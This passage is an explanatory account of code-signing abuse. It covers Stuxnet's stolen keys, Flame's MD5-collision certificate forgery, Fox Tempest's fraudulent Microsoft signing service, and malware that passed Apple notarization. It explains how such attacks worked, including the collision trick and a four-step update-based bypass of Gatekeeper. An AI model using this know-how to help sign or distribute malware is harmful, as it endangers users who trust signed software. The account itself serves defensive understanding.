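Revoking Realtek's certificate achieved even less. *Certified uncertainty*, an item by the security firm Sophos that survives in G5 Cyber Security's copy, reports that the certificate had already expired on 11 June. Under the ordinary rules, a new signature with an honest timestamp would have been invalid from that day on, five weeks before VeriSign revoked the certificate. Only a revocation backdated to January could have invalidated the existing drivers, and it would also have invalidated the software Realtek itself had signed since then.

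JMicron's certificate had two more years to run, so the attackers could have kept using it if it hadn't been revoked. In both cases, though, people whose computers were already infected depended on antivirus updates to remove the worm and on Microsoft's fixes for the Windows flaws it spread through.

### How the attackers got the keys

Nobody has publicly established whether the signing keys were taken from Realtek and JMicron, or how. An intruder or a disloyal employee could have signed the drivers on the companies' own equipment without copying the keys.

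Securelist's *Stuxnet and stolen certificates* suggested that Realtek and JMicron had both been infected with a trojan such as Zeus, which collects certificates from the computers it infects, and that Stuxnet's makers had used or bought the stolen certificates. Abrams doubted this because Zeus was a tool for bank fraud, and he suspected that its operators wanted website certificates for imitating banks. He leaned towards an inside job, because both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, Taiwan. That is weak evidence, as the park houses hundreds of technology firms, and two chip companies picked at random from Taiwan might well both be there.

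Later attacks made a deliberate campaign more plausible. Duqu, a spying program from 2011 that shares code with Stuxnet, had a driver signed with a key belonging to C-Media, a Taiwanese maker of audio chips. Duqu 2.0, its successor, used a certificate from the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. In all, the three related operations used keys or certificates from four Taiwanese hardware companies. CDRinfo reported in 2015 that Kaspersky thought the Duqu certificates had probably not come from an open market, because no other malware had turned up with them. Kaspersky thought the attackers had probably broken into the manufacturers to get them, but had no confirmation from any of the companies.

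### Flame and the forged certificate

Flame, a large spying program that researchers discovered in the Middle East in May 2012, could pass itself off as a Windows update. An infected computer offered the fake update to others on the same local network, and they installed it because its signature led back to a Microsoft root certificate. Flame's makers had forged a certificate for a key of their own rather than stealing a key from Microsoft.

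The forgery worked because a CA signs the hash of a certificate, not the certificate itself. If two certificates have the same hash, which is called a collision, a signature on one is also valid on the other. For example, with the toy RSA key from the first section (n = 33, e = 3, d = 7), a CA that signs a harmless certificate with a hash of 4 produces the signature 16. Suppose the applicant has also prepared a second certificate that has the same hash but grants the right to sign code in Microsoft's name. He copies the signature onto it. A checker computes 16^3 mod 33, gets 4, and accepts the second certificate, even though the CA never saw it.

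Collisions always exist because there are more possible files than hashes, so a hash function's security depends on how hard they are to find. For a hash of k bits, trial and error finds some colliding pair after about 2^(k/2) attempts, whereas matching a particular existing file takes about 2^k. MD5 is an old function with 128-bit hashes, so finding a collision should have taken about 2^64 attempts, or 18 billion billion. In 2004 Chinese cryptographers published a far quicker method, and in 2008 an international team used MD5 collisions and about 200 games consoles to forge a CA certificate as a demonstration.

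Flame's makers needed Microsoft to sign a new certificate whose contents they could partly choose and predict. They could not forge a match for an old one, because creating a file with the same hash as an existing file is still infeasible, even with MD5.

Flame's makers exploited a little-known Microsoft service that automatically issued certificates to companies when they activated licences for remote logins to Windows servers. The service still used MD5, and its certificates led back to a Microsoft root without any restriction against signing code. On versions of Windows before Vista, such a certificate could sign code without any forgery. Newer versions would have rejected it because of a field they did not recognise, so Flame's makers used an MD5 collision to produce a certificate in which Windows ignored that field. When the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed the forged certificate,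 he found a variant of the collision attack that nobody had published, so the makers had probably employed skilled cryptographers of their own.

| | Stuxnet | Flame |
|---|---|---|
| Key that signed the program | The named publisher's | The attackers' own |
| Certificate | Genuine | Forged |
| What failed | The publisher's control of its key | The hash function, and Microsoft's limits on what its certificates could do |
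| What the victim could do | Revoke one certificate | Distrust the issuing CAs and retire MD5 |

On 3 June 2012 Microsoft released an emergency update that added three of its own intermediate certificates to Windows' list of untrusted certificates. It could not have dealt with Flame by revoking certificates one at a time, because a forged certificate does not appear in the issuer's records and there might have been others. Microsoft also stopped the licensing system from issuing certificates that could sign code. It later restricted the use of MD5 in certificates generally, since MD5's weakness had already been public for almost eight years when the emergency update came out.

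### NVIDIA, 2022

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker NVIDIA and published some of what it took, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Within days, researchers found malware signed with the certificates, including remote-control programs and a tool for extracting passwords.

Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. This should have made it hard to use them for ordinary programs, since no genuine timestamp from 2022 could place a new signature inside the validity period. For new drivers, Windows 10 had generally required Microsoft's own signature since 2016, but to keep old hardware working it made an exception for drivers signed under certificates issued before 29 July 2015. The certificate that expired in 2014 clearly qualified, so twelve years after Stuxnet, Windows would still load a new malicious driver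 signed with a stolen key that NVIDIA had long since stopped using.

Microsoft moved to close the exception four years later. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, explains that the old cross-signing programme left driver makers to guard their own keys, which led to abuse and theft. Microsoft ended the programme in 2021, but Windows kept trusting many of its certificates after they expired. Under a policy that began with the April 2026 updates, current versions of Windows by default load only drivers that Microsoft has tested, scanned for malware and signed itself, plus a list of reputable older ones.

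Before enforcing the new policy on a computer, Windows 11 monitors which drivers the computer loads over at least 100 hours of use and three restarts. If the policy would block any of them, Windows leaves it off and starts counting again. A computer that regularly uses an old, unlisted driver could therefore remain without protection indefinitely.

Once the policy is active, a key stolen from a company like Realtek is no longer enough to get a new driver loaded, because the driver must also pass Microsoft's review. This is harder, but in 2021 Microsoft acknowledged that it had signed a malicious driver known as Netfilter. Key theft also remains a danger for ordinary programs, and publishers still have to replace certificates that may have leaked, as OpenAI did for its Mac apps.

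### The state of the mathematics in December 2026

Flame's makers exploited a hash function that cryptographers already knew was weak. In December 2026 the question arose whether other cryptography in use had previously unknown weaknesses.

In a joint statement on 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, not in particular programs. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

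Government agencies had responded before the statement appeared. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that in its guidance the NSA tells operators to remove several methods the government has not approved, including some widely used to sign software. The guidance does not describe those methods as broken or weakened. For systems that cannot switch yet, the NSA temporarily allows longer keys for the older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, which is already the minimum for code-signing certificates.

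Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and that the agency kept its existing timetable. NIST (2026), which sets the post-quantum standards, said it remained confident in them.

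*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some outsiders' guesses about the rest. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common basis for signatures, was affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the most common elliptic curves were probably weaker than believed but that RSA might be adequate for now. They differ on RSA, which most Windows code signing uses, and no agency has confirmed either view. The public statements do not show that anyone can forge a signature on software.

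If someone found a practical way to forge signatures under a common algorithm, the damage would be wider than in any of the cases above. An attacker could sign as Realtek without stealing its key, so storing the key in tamper-resistant hardware would not help. If the timestamp authority used the same algorithm, the attacker might also forge the timestamp, making new malware look years old. Revoking individual certificates would do little, and software makers would have to stop accepting the algorithm, as Microsoft eventually did with MD5.

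### How far signing has moved to post-quantum algorithms

Signing is less far along than encryption in the move to post-quantum cryptography. The NCSC estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a finding by the US research organisation MITRE that products with post-quantum key exchange (the step that sets up an encrypted connection) are already shipping, while signatures lag behind.

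It made sense to do encryption first, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and read it once he has the means, but he cannot forge a signature in the past. A US executive order of June 2026 follows the same sequence, giving important government systems until 2030 to change their key exchange and until 2031 to change their signatures.

Windows does not yet accept post-quantum code-signing certificates from public CAs. At a meeting in May recorded by the CA/Browser Forum (2026), a Microsoft representative said the company had no current plans to accept post-quantum root certificates for code signing, and estimated that Windows would support post-quantum code signing during 2027. She expected Windows to use composite signatures, which combine an old algorithm with a new one so that a forger would have to break both.

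She also said that signing hardware lagged behind the software and the standards. Because of the Forum's hardware rule, a small firm like Larkfield could not get a certificate for a post-quantum key kept on an ordinary computer.

Microsoft has firmer plans for the files it signs itself. In August, its *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* (2026) set out a move to 3,072-bit RSA and a longer hash, SHA-384, by the end of 2026, and to post-quantum signatures by default in 2027, with allowances for older systems. In Microsoft's tests, Windows accepted the new signatures, but some applications failed because their developers had written them to expect a particular certificate or algorithm. After the NSA's warning, Microsoft joined seven other companies in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which supports moving to post-quantum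 cryptography as soon as possible but sets no new date for code signing.

The new algorithms have been studied for less time than RSA, which dates from the 1970s. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was then still a candidate. No production system was affected. Days before the December warnings, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for present systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice schemes. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations need to be able to change algorithms quickly and should not rely on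 only one.

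## Fox Tempest: certificates issued to false identities

Fox Tempest is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that signed other criminals' malware for a fee. The group applied to Microsoft for genuine certificates under false identities, and got more than a thousand before Microsoft took it to court in May 2026. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, had used keys belonging to two companies, and Flame's makers had forged a certificate.

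### Microsoft's signing service

The certificates came from Artifact Signing, a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft introduced it in 2024 as Trusted Signing and renamed it in January 2026. Subscriptions start at $9.99 a month, and subscribers do not have to buy a certificate or a hardware token.

To use it, Larkfield would open an Azure account and submit its company details, sometimes with registration papers. Microsoft says it completes most validations within a few business days. Larkfield's signing tool would then send PhotoSort's hash to Azure, and Microsoft would sign it with a private key that stays in Microsoft's hardware. Each certificate is in Larkfield's name and lasts 72 hours, after which the service can issue another. The signature also gives PhotoSort what Microsoft calls "base reputation" with SmartScreen.

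Larkfield's office holds no signing key that a thief could copy, but anyone Microsoft accepts as Larkfield can sign software as Larkfield for as long as the account stays open.

### A year of signing for hire

In the data of Zhao and colleagues, which end in 2024, attackers abused Microsoft's certificates less than its market share would predict. By early 2025, criminals were signing malware with three-day Microsoft certificates, according to Techzine's *Microsoft Trusted Signing misused for malware*. A company needed three years of activity to qualify, but individuals could get approval more easily. From 2 April 2025, Microsoft limited new customers to US and Canadian organisations with at least three years of verifiable history. It said it wanted to refine the service before full release, and did not mention abuse.

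Fox Tempest's website, SignSpace, first appeared eight weeks later, on 29 May. Customers logged in, uploaded a file and got it back signed. Microsoft attributes over a thousand certificates to the group, along with hundreds of Azure subscriptions and tenants (the separate areas that Azure gives each customer organisation). Since applicants had to pass an identity check, Microsoft concluded that the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Only organisations from those two countries could still join, although the group may have opened some accounts before the restriction.

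*Disrupting Fox Tempest*, Microsoft's announcement of its lawsuit, mentions both fabricated identities and impersonated organisations. A CA can catch an invented company by looking it up in the register, but that check won't expose an impostor who submits a real company's details. Microsoft's public account does not explain how the impostors passed its checks. Nearly everything known about the group comes from Microsoft, which was both the CA that the group deceived and the plaintiff.

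A seller known as SamCodeSign had been selling certificates since at least 2020. Customers filled in an online form, in English and Russian, and joined a queue. Microsoft's investigators approached him using undercover personas. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool*, he charged $5,000 for the ordinary queue, $7,500 for priority and $9,500 for expedited service. Microsoft's report gives the top price as $9,000. Microsoft says the business brought in millions of dollars. At these prices, each million represents about 105 to 200 sales.

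In February 2026 the group began giving customers access to virtual machines already set up for signing, which it rented from the hosting company Cloudzy.

### From a fake Teams installer to ransomware

One of the customers was Vanilla Tempest, Microsoft's name for a gang that uses the Rhysida ransomware. The gang made a malicious program called MSTeamsSetup.exe, which imitated the Microsoft Teams installer, and Fox Tempest signed it. The gang then bought search advertisements that led people looking for Teams to fake download pages. Running the file installed Oyster, which gives an intruder lasting remote access to the computer. In some cases the gang used that access to deploy Rhysida, which encrypts a victim's files and steals data.

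Microsoft now says the gang began using the signing service in June 2025. Help Net Security's *Microsoft revokes 200 certs used to sign malicious Teams installers* reported in October 2025 that Microsoft had earlier said the gang began signing Oyster in early September. The gang also used certificates from the CAs SSL.com, DigiCert and GlobalSign, so it did not depend on Microsoft's service alone. Rhysida's best-known attacks, on the British Library in 2023 and Seattle-Tacoma airport in 2024, happened before SignSpace existed.

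Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel had been following the same campaign independently. In *Certified OysterLoader* (Walton, 2025), he wrote that the gang "or a supplier of theirs" had found a way to abuse Microsoft's service at scale. He observed that often no more than five of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged a new Oyster file, and that it could take several days for more to do so. The signature only partly explains the low detection, because the gang also disguised the program's code with a packing tool, and nobody has measured how many victims there would have been without the signature.

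The publisher's name could have made some of them suspicious. Walton's list of signers includes names that suggest a home-inspection firm and a property manager. Anyone who noticed such a name on a Microsoft Teams installer had good reason to stop. Such mismatches are common, according to *A signed PDF viewer that quietly takes orders* (2026), from the malware blog Rogue Authority. An AI model writes the blog's posts, and its team has reported more than 2,500 signed malware samples. But a mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since honest companies also sell products under brand names.

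### Why nobody had to steal a key

Fox Tempest's certificates were wrong from the day Microsoft issued them, unlike Realtek's certificate in the Stuxnet case, which was correct when the CA issued it. Microsoft's mistake was accepting the applicant as the company named in the application. The keys stayed in Microsoft's hardware throughout, and the signatures correctly showed that the files had not changed since signing.

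Protecting keys better would not have prevented this. The impersonated company had no signing key and may never have heard of Artifact Signing, so it could not have reported a theft. An investigator also could not compare the certificate with one on the company's genuine software, as ESET did with JMicron, because a home-inspection firm probably doesn't publish software.

### What a 72-hour certificate limits

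A thief who copied the key to a 72-hour certificate could sign with it for at most three days, compared with up to 460 days for other new certificates.

With a short certificate lifetime, revocation also invalidates fewer genuine releases. Suppose Larkfield signs monthly releases of PhotoSort with one year-long certificate, and someone steals the key. If the CA backdates the revocation to the day it issued the certificate, the signatures on about twelve genuine releases become invalid. With three-day certificates, backdating would invalidate one release at most.

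The holder of a fraudulent account, however, can keep requesting new certificates. An account that survives for 90 days can use thirty 72-hour certificates in a row. Expiry also has no effect on malware that the holder has already signed and timestamped. Zhao and colleagues found that malware signed under a real company's borrowed identity reached VirusTotal an average of 25 days after signing, and malware signed under an invented identity after 39 days. A 72-hour certificate would have expired weeks earlier.

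A fraudster can keep obtaining certificates until Microsoft closes the account. A thousand certificates across hundreds of tenants is only a handful each, enough for perhaps a week or two of continuous signing. This suggests that accounts did not last long, though the operators may have switched between them to avoid attention. By October 2025 Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates connected with the Rhysida gang, and Walton reports that it revoked most of them before they were used on malware that reached victims. These early revocations are evidence for monitoring accounts closely rather than for short certificate lifetimes. Even so, the group was still operating seven months later.

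Walton also thought that 72 hours was too short for the usual business of buying and reselling certificates. Fox Tempest avoided the problem by keeping the accounts and selling signatures.

### The certificate trade in 2017

Kozák, Kwon and colleagues documented the older business of selling certificates in *Issued for Abuse* (2018). They searched 28 forums, four general black markets and dozens of other sites, and found four leading sellers of Windows signing certificates. An ordinary certificate cost $350 to $500. One seller charged double for a certificate that already had a good reputation with SmartScreen. According to another seller's website, earning that reputation took 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless software. EV certificates cost $1,600 to $3,000, and the seller had to post the buyer a hardware token.

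All four said they got their certificates directly from CAs and sold each to only one customer. They did not seem worried about revocation, which they said usually "takes ages".

One of the sellers opened an online shop that displayed its stock, which the researchers checked every five minutes for 104 days from 25 August 2017. The shop sold 41 certificates for a total of $16,150: 29 from Comodo at $350 each and 12 from Thawte at $500 each. Certificates often sold out within a day.

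To find out where such certificates ended up, the researchers collected 14,221 malware files with valid signatures, made under 1,163 certificates. The shop's owner had said that his certificates named British companies. Thawte had issued five of the collected certificates in the names of British publishers during the 104-day observation period, each on a day when the shop added a Thawte certificate to its stock. The shop added eleven Thawte certificates in all, so if the five issue dates had been random, the chance of all five falling on those days would be at most (11/104)^5, or about 1 in 75,000. The true chance is somewhat higher, because CAs presumably issue few certificates at weekends, but coincidence is still unlikely.

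The researchers also measured how soon after issue each certificate was first used to sign malware, using the 603 certificates that appeared on files with trusted timestamps. In the largest group of connected malware families, about 60% of the certificates had signed malware within a month. If thieves had stolen the keys at random times during a one-year certificate's life, the share would be about 8%. Kozák and colleagues concluded that criminals had held most of these certificates from the start, whereas earlier research on malware from 2003 to 2014 had found mostly stolen keys. Outside the largest group, a smaller share signed malware that early, so theft probably remained common there.

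| | Sellers in 2017 | Fox Tempest, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer bought | A certificate and the use of its key | Signatures on the customer's files |
| Price | $350–500, or $1,600–3,000 for EV | $5,000–9,500 |
| Life of a certificate | Usually one to three years | 72 hours |
| Known scale | 41 certificates and $16,150 in 104 days, at one shop | Over 1,000 certificates and millions of dollars in about a year |

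The prices are not directly comparable, because a buyer in 2017 could sign any number of files until the certificate expired or the CA revoked it. Still, signing had become a much bigger business. Kozák and colleagues looked for services that would sign a customer's malware and found none, though they knew of reports that some had existed earlier.

Rule changes may have encouraged the shift. In 2017 a seller could send an ordinary certificate and its key as a file. Under the hardware rule of June 2023, a seller must either ship a device or sign for the customer. Signing for customers makes the seller easier to disrupt. A buyer in 2017 kept a working key even if the seller shut down, but Fox Tempest's customers needed a new signature whenever they changed their malware.

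### The takedown and what followed

Microsoft filed a civil suit in a federal court in New York on 5 May 2026, obtained an order three days later and made the case public on 19 May. The suit names Vanilla Tempest as a co-conspirator. Microsoft seized the SignSpace website, closed about 1,000 accounts, blocked access to Fox Tempest's code and, with Cloudzy's help, disabled hundreds of virtual machines. It has also revoked over a thousand certificates.

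SamCodeSign then refused to sell to the undercover investigators. Microsoft reported a significant fall in new Fox Tempest certificates, but it also saw the group trying to move its customers to another code-signing service.

Microsoft was still working with the FBI and Europol to identify the operators when the case became public. As of July 2026, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of such cases, mentioned no arrests over Fox Tempest, though it recorded arrests in some of the others.

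Six months after the takedown, malware signed with a Microsoft-issued certificate turned up again. Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026) describes a remote-control program disguised as a phone photo, with a certificate valid from 10 to 13 November in the name of a company in Dublin. No public evidence links Fox Tempest to the program. By 17 November Microsoft had revoked the certificate with effect from the moment of issue. That was quick compared with the cases Zhao and colleagues studied, but the certificate had already been used to sign the malware.

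### Stricter checks and small developers

Kozák and colleagues asked CAs to vet applicants more thoroughly. They found that the British companies behind the five Thawte certificates were all young, some only about a month old when they got a certificate. A minimum age for companies would have excluded them. Microsoft had such a rule by September 2024, when one of its employees told an applicant, in Microsoft's *identity validation for code signing*, that the service could not validate organisations less than three years old. The rule stops newly created shell companies but not someone who borrows the identity of an older firm, and it may encourage fraudsters to do that.

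An honest new company cannot get around the rule this way. One developer complained to Microsoft in 2025 that his one-year-old company did not qualify. Another, who had used the service for ten months, could not renew his validation because the service was restricted to the United States and Canada. By mid-2026 Microsoft had opened the service to organisations in the European Union and the United Kingdom, but individual developers still had to be in the United States or Canada.

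Established firms can fail identity validation too. Davis (2026) wrote in *Identity Validation Failed* that his company had obtained certificates from other CAs for 20 years, but that Microsoft's service rejected it within 15 minutes and gave no reason. In June a small Nevada company was told on Microsoft's support forum that there was no documented way to overturn a refusal after three failed attempts to supply documents, and was advised to buy a certificate from a commercial CA. Microsoft said in May that it had strengthened verification in response to Fox Tempest, but neither case shows that the new checks caused the refusal. People seldom post on a support forum when validation succeeds, so the complaints can't show how often honest applicants fail.

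Suppose 10,000 publishers apply, 100 of them frauds, and the check rejects 90% of the frauds and 2% of the honest applicants. It then rejects 90 frauds and 198 honest publishers, so more than two-thirds of those rejected are honest. The frauds can also try again under other names. If each false identity has a 10% chance of passing, a criminal with 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.9^20). Larkfield has only one identity, and if the check wrongly rejects it, a second attempt with the same papers may well fail for the same reason.

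Stricter checks still raise a criminal's costs, because each account uses up more identities. With customers paying $5,000 or more, Fox Tempest could afford many of them. Impostors can get even the strictest grade of certificate, extended validation (EV). Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026) reports malware signed with a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice.

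Monitoring accounts after approval puts less of the burden on small developers. Microsoft is better placed to do this than a CA that hands over a certificate and never sees what the customer signs. Artifact Signing receives only a file's hash, so it can't scan the program, but Microsoft can look for Artifact Signing certificates on malware its antivirus software finds and close the accounts behind them. This works only after some malware has been found, and the criminal can return under a new name. Rogue Authority's *A font with no letters* (2026) describes a December 2026 case in which malware was signed under an SSL.com certificate in one person's name. After the CA revoked it, the same build appeared with another SSL.com certificate in a different person's name.

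## Apple notarization: a scan added to the developer's name

To distribute a Mac app outside Apple's App Store, a developer has to sign it and submit it to Apple for a process called notarization. An automated system scans the whole program for malware, whereas Microsoft's signing service receives only a hash. If the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket for that version, and macOS checks for the ticket before it opens the app for the first time. The user therefore learns something about the program as well as its signer, though less than she might assume.

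### The path of a Mac app

Suppose Larkfield wants to offer a Mac version of PhotoSort on its own website. It first needs a Developer ID certificate, which Apple issues for software distributed outside the App Store. Apple is therefore both the CA and the maker of the operating system that checks the certificate. Only the holder of the team's developer account can create the certificate, according to Apple's *Signing your apps for Gatekeeper*.

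Larkfield signs PhotoSort, adds a trusted timestamp and turns on the "hardened runtime", a set of restrictions that protect a running app from other code. By default, for example, a hardened app loads only libraries that Apple or the app's developer has signed. Larkfield then uploads the app to Apple. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* describes an automated service that scans the upload for malicious content and checks it for signing errors, usually in less than an hour. In the 2019 talk *All About Notarization*, an Apple engineer reported that 99% of the past year's submissions had received an answer within 15 minutes.

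If the service finds no problem, it issues the ticket. Larkfield can attach ("staple") the ticket to PhotoSort without invalidating its own signature, and Apple also publishes the ticket online.

When a user opens the downloaded app, macOS's Gatekeeper checks that it comes from an identified developer, that Apple has notarized it and that nobody has altered it. Gatekeeper looks for the ticket both in the app and online. The ticket has to match the app's contents, so an attacker can't staple PhotoSort's ticket to a password stealer. If these checks pass, macOS shows a dialog saying that Apple notarized the app, and the user decides whether to open it.

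By default, macOS blocks an app that has no ticket. Users can override the block unless their employer has disabled that option, as Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* explains. The Eclectic Light Company's *XProtect ascendant* (2024) reports that Apple made overriding the block harder that year by requiring users to give permission in the Privacy & Security settings. Some developers of harmless unnotarized software complained, but the change also hindered people distributing malware.

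Apple introduced notarization in 2018. It first required notarization in macOS 10.14.5, for software signed with new Developer ID certificates, and extended the requirement in macOS 10.15 to all Developer ID software built after 1 June 2019.

### What a ticket shows

Apple's documentation stresses that notarization "is not App Review". People help review apps for the Mac App Store. Apple then signs those apps itself, and they run in a sandbox that limits their access to other apps' data. A notarized app carries the developer's signature and does not have to run in a sandbox, and normally nobody at Apple has looked at it. Larkfield could probably get a ticket for a version of PhotoSort that files every picture under the wrong date.

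Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* defines a notarization ticket as proof that Apple received a copy of the code to check for malware and that "no known malware was found". The scan can therefore miss malware that is new to Apple, and it can't examine code that wasn't uploaded.

A notarization ticket does not identify the developer either. Apple treats signing and notarization as independent steps, and anyone in the distribution chain can submit a signed app for notarization. In 2019 the developer Thomas Clement found that someone else had notarized the latest version of his app.

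Apple discloses little about how the scan works. The security researcher Thomas Reed, quoted in Michael Tsai's blog post *Dynamic Notarization Checks?* (2026), infers from the scan's speed that no human is involved, and says nobody outside Apple really understands the process. In April 2026 the developer Tyler Hall noticed that his server was receiving traffic from two builds he had just submitted, which suggests Apple runs at least some of the apps it receives. Running an app can reveal behaviour that is hard to see in its code, but an attacker who controls the server the app contacts can send something harmless while Apple is running the app.

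Apple's *Q&A with the Mac notary service team* (2024) explains that the team also builds a profile of each developer's software, partly so that new malware signatures don't block legitimate apps by mistake. The team selects some uploads for further analysis. If an account's activity or the software it submits changes drastically, Apple may suspend the account while it investigates.

### Revoking a ticket or a certificate

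Each ticket covers one version of one app, while a developer may use the same certificate to sign years of releases. Suppose a thief uses Larkfield's key to sign and notarize a malicious "PhotoSort 3.1". Larkfield can ask Apple to revoke the ticket for that version, and the genuine versions 3.0 and 3.2 will still open because they have their own tickets.

Revoking the certificate also stops the thief from using it to sign anything else that macOS will accept, but it can block Larkfield's genuine apps too. According to Kandji's *macOS Security Features*, when Apple discovers new malware, it may revoke both the developer's certificate and the ticket.

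Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer and prominent critic of notarization, argued in 2019 that Apple had encouraged a "myth" that revoking a Developer ID certificate must invalidate every app signed with it. If revocation can be more selective, notarization tickets add less. But in OpenAI's case in 2026, revocation did block genuine older apps.

### Johnson's case against the scan

Johnson made his main argument before notarization became compulsory for most developers. Michael Tsai's blog's *The True and False Security Benefits of Mac App Notarization* (2019) quotes it at length. Many Mac apps update themselves, and Johnson pointed out that malware could use the same ability:

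1. The attacker submits an innocent app, and Apple notarizes it.
2. A victim downloads the app, and Gatekeeper lets it open.
3. The app contacts the attacker's server, which now supplies malware as an "update".
4. The app removes the quarantine mark from the new file, so Gatekeeper does not check it.

macOS attaches a quarantine mark to files from the internet, which prompts Gatekeeper to check them. A program that is already running can remove the mark from files it has fetched.

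Johnson concluded that the scan was "security theater". He argued that serious malware authors would not send Apple their malware, while honest developers would have to submit every release and wait. The day before he wrote, Apple's status page had shown two 90-minute outages of the notary service. He proposed that Apple drop the malware check and notarize apps as soon as developers submit them.

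Developers still report long delays. In a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, *Notary submissions stuck In Progress across at least four teams*, they described uploads stuck for about six days, including a trivial test program of a few kilobytes. Apple's status page showed the service as working throughout. On his blog, Michael Tsai (2025) quotes a developer whose submissions stalled for days and who says Apple terminated his account after he wrote to its support staff. Tsai doubted that the malware check added much to code signing and macOS's built-in malware detection.

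Kyle Howells, another developer, worried that once every app needed a ticket, Apple could refuse tickets for reasons unrelated to malware and run the Mac like an App Store. The journalist Jason Snell replied that this was possible but that he did not think Apple intended it.

### Shlayer, 2020

In the first well-known failure, Apple's scan missed a common malicious program that did not need the trick Johnson described to pass. In August 2020 Peter Dantini found a website distributing adware in a fake Adobe Flash installer, and the security researcher Patrick Wardle confirmed that Apple had notarized the installer. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac* (2020), it was the first notarized Mac malware they knew of. The installer contained Shlayer, which had been described as the most prevalent malware on Macs, and another adware program called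 Bundlore.

Apple revoked the developer certificates behind the installer on Friday 28 August. By Sunday the attackers were distributing new installers that Apple had also notarized. Wardle, quoted in Mac Performance Guide (2020), reports that the attackers signed a new installer that same Friday, probably after Apple's revocation, and that the old and new versions were almost identical.

Howard Oakley, who writes The Eclectic Light Company's site, thought a quick scan was unlikely to catch Shlayer because its makers changed it so often. He and others had assumed that Apple would follow the quick scan with slower analysis. Notarizing the nearly identical second version is harder to excuse, because by then Apple knew about the first and had a copy to compare with new submissions.

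### MacSync and CrashStealer

MacSync is malware that steals passwords and other data from Macs. Its distributors used to rely on persuading victims to drag a file into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, or to paste a command there. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) describes a version that needed neither. Xhaflaire's team at Jamf, which sells management and security software for Macs, found a signed and notarized app posing as an installer for a messaging service. When a victim opened the app, it downloaded and ran a script from a server. The script was the same MacSync code the team had seen in earlier attacks.

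Before running the script, the app removed its quarantine mark, as Johnson had predicted six years earlier. The attackers had also padded the download with unrelated PDF files. On VirusTotal, some samples triggered only one antivirus engine and others up to thirteen. When Xhaflaire first checked, Apple had revoked none of the app's hashes. Jamf then reported the developer's account to Apple, which revoked the certificate.

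CrashStealer, another password stealer, reached its victims in much the same way. The notarized part was an app called Werkbit (Xhaflaire, 2026, *CrashStealer*). famesystems describes it as a fake meeting tool with the same name as an unrelated German business program. Werkbit's certificate named an individual developer. After launch, the app fetched instructions from the code-hosting site GitHub and then downloaded the stealer from the attackers' server.

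The stealer imitated Apple's crash reporter and prompted the user for their login password. It then searched for data from about 80 cryptocurrency wallets and 14 password managers. Werkbit's script had signed the stealer on the victim's Mac with only an ad hoc signature, which does not identify the signer.

The attackers registered Werkbit's web address in late June 2026, and Jamf was detecting the stealer on customers' Macs by early July. Xhaflaire's article of 13 July reports that Jamf alerted Apple to the developer's account, but it does not mention a revocation.

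| | Shlayer (2020) | MacSync (2025) | CrashStealer (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Apple scanned | An installer containing adware | An app that downloaded the malware | An app that downloaded the malware |
| Source of the harmful code | The notarized file | A server, after launch | A server, after launch |
| What Apple revoked | Certificates, on 28 August 2020 | The certificate, after Jamf's report; no date given | No revocation mentioned in Jamf's article of 13 July 2026 |

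Everything the ticket and signature established about CrashStealer may have been true. The app's bytes were unchanged, the key matched the certificate, and Apple had probably found no known malware because the upload contained none. The victim's mistake was to infer that the app was safe to open. macOS does check software for known malicious content on first launch, even if it arrived without a quarantine mark, but a new stealer may not be on Apple's list yet.

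These cases don't show how much malware the scan stops, because outside researchers can find the malicious apps Apple approved but rarely see the ones it rejected. MacSync's earlier methods are some evidence that Gatekeeper hinders attackers, since the attackers would have had little reason to ask people to paste commands into Terminal if they could easily have sent an app that opened normally.

### A record and an off switch

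Oakley answered Johnson within two days, in The Eclectic Light Company's *There's more to notarization than that* (2019). He thought Johnson had focused too much on the scan. Notarization also gives Apple a complete copy of every app distributed this way and a history of each developer's submissions. If a new version of one of Oakley's apps were submitted with a stranger's certificate, built in a country where he doesn't work, Apple could refuse the ticket until it had an explanation.

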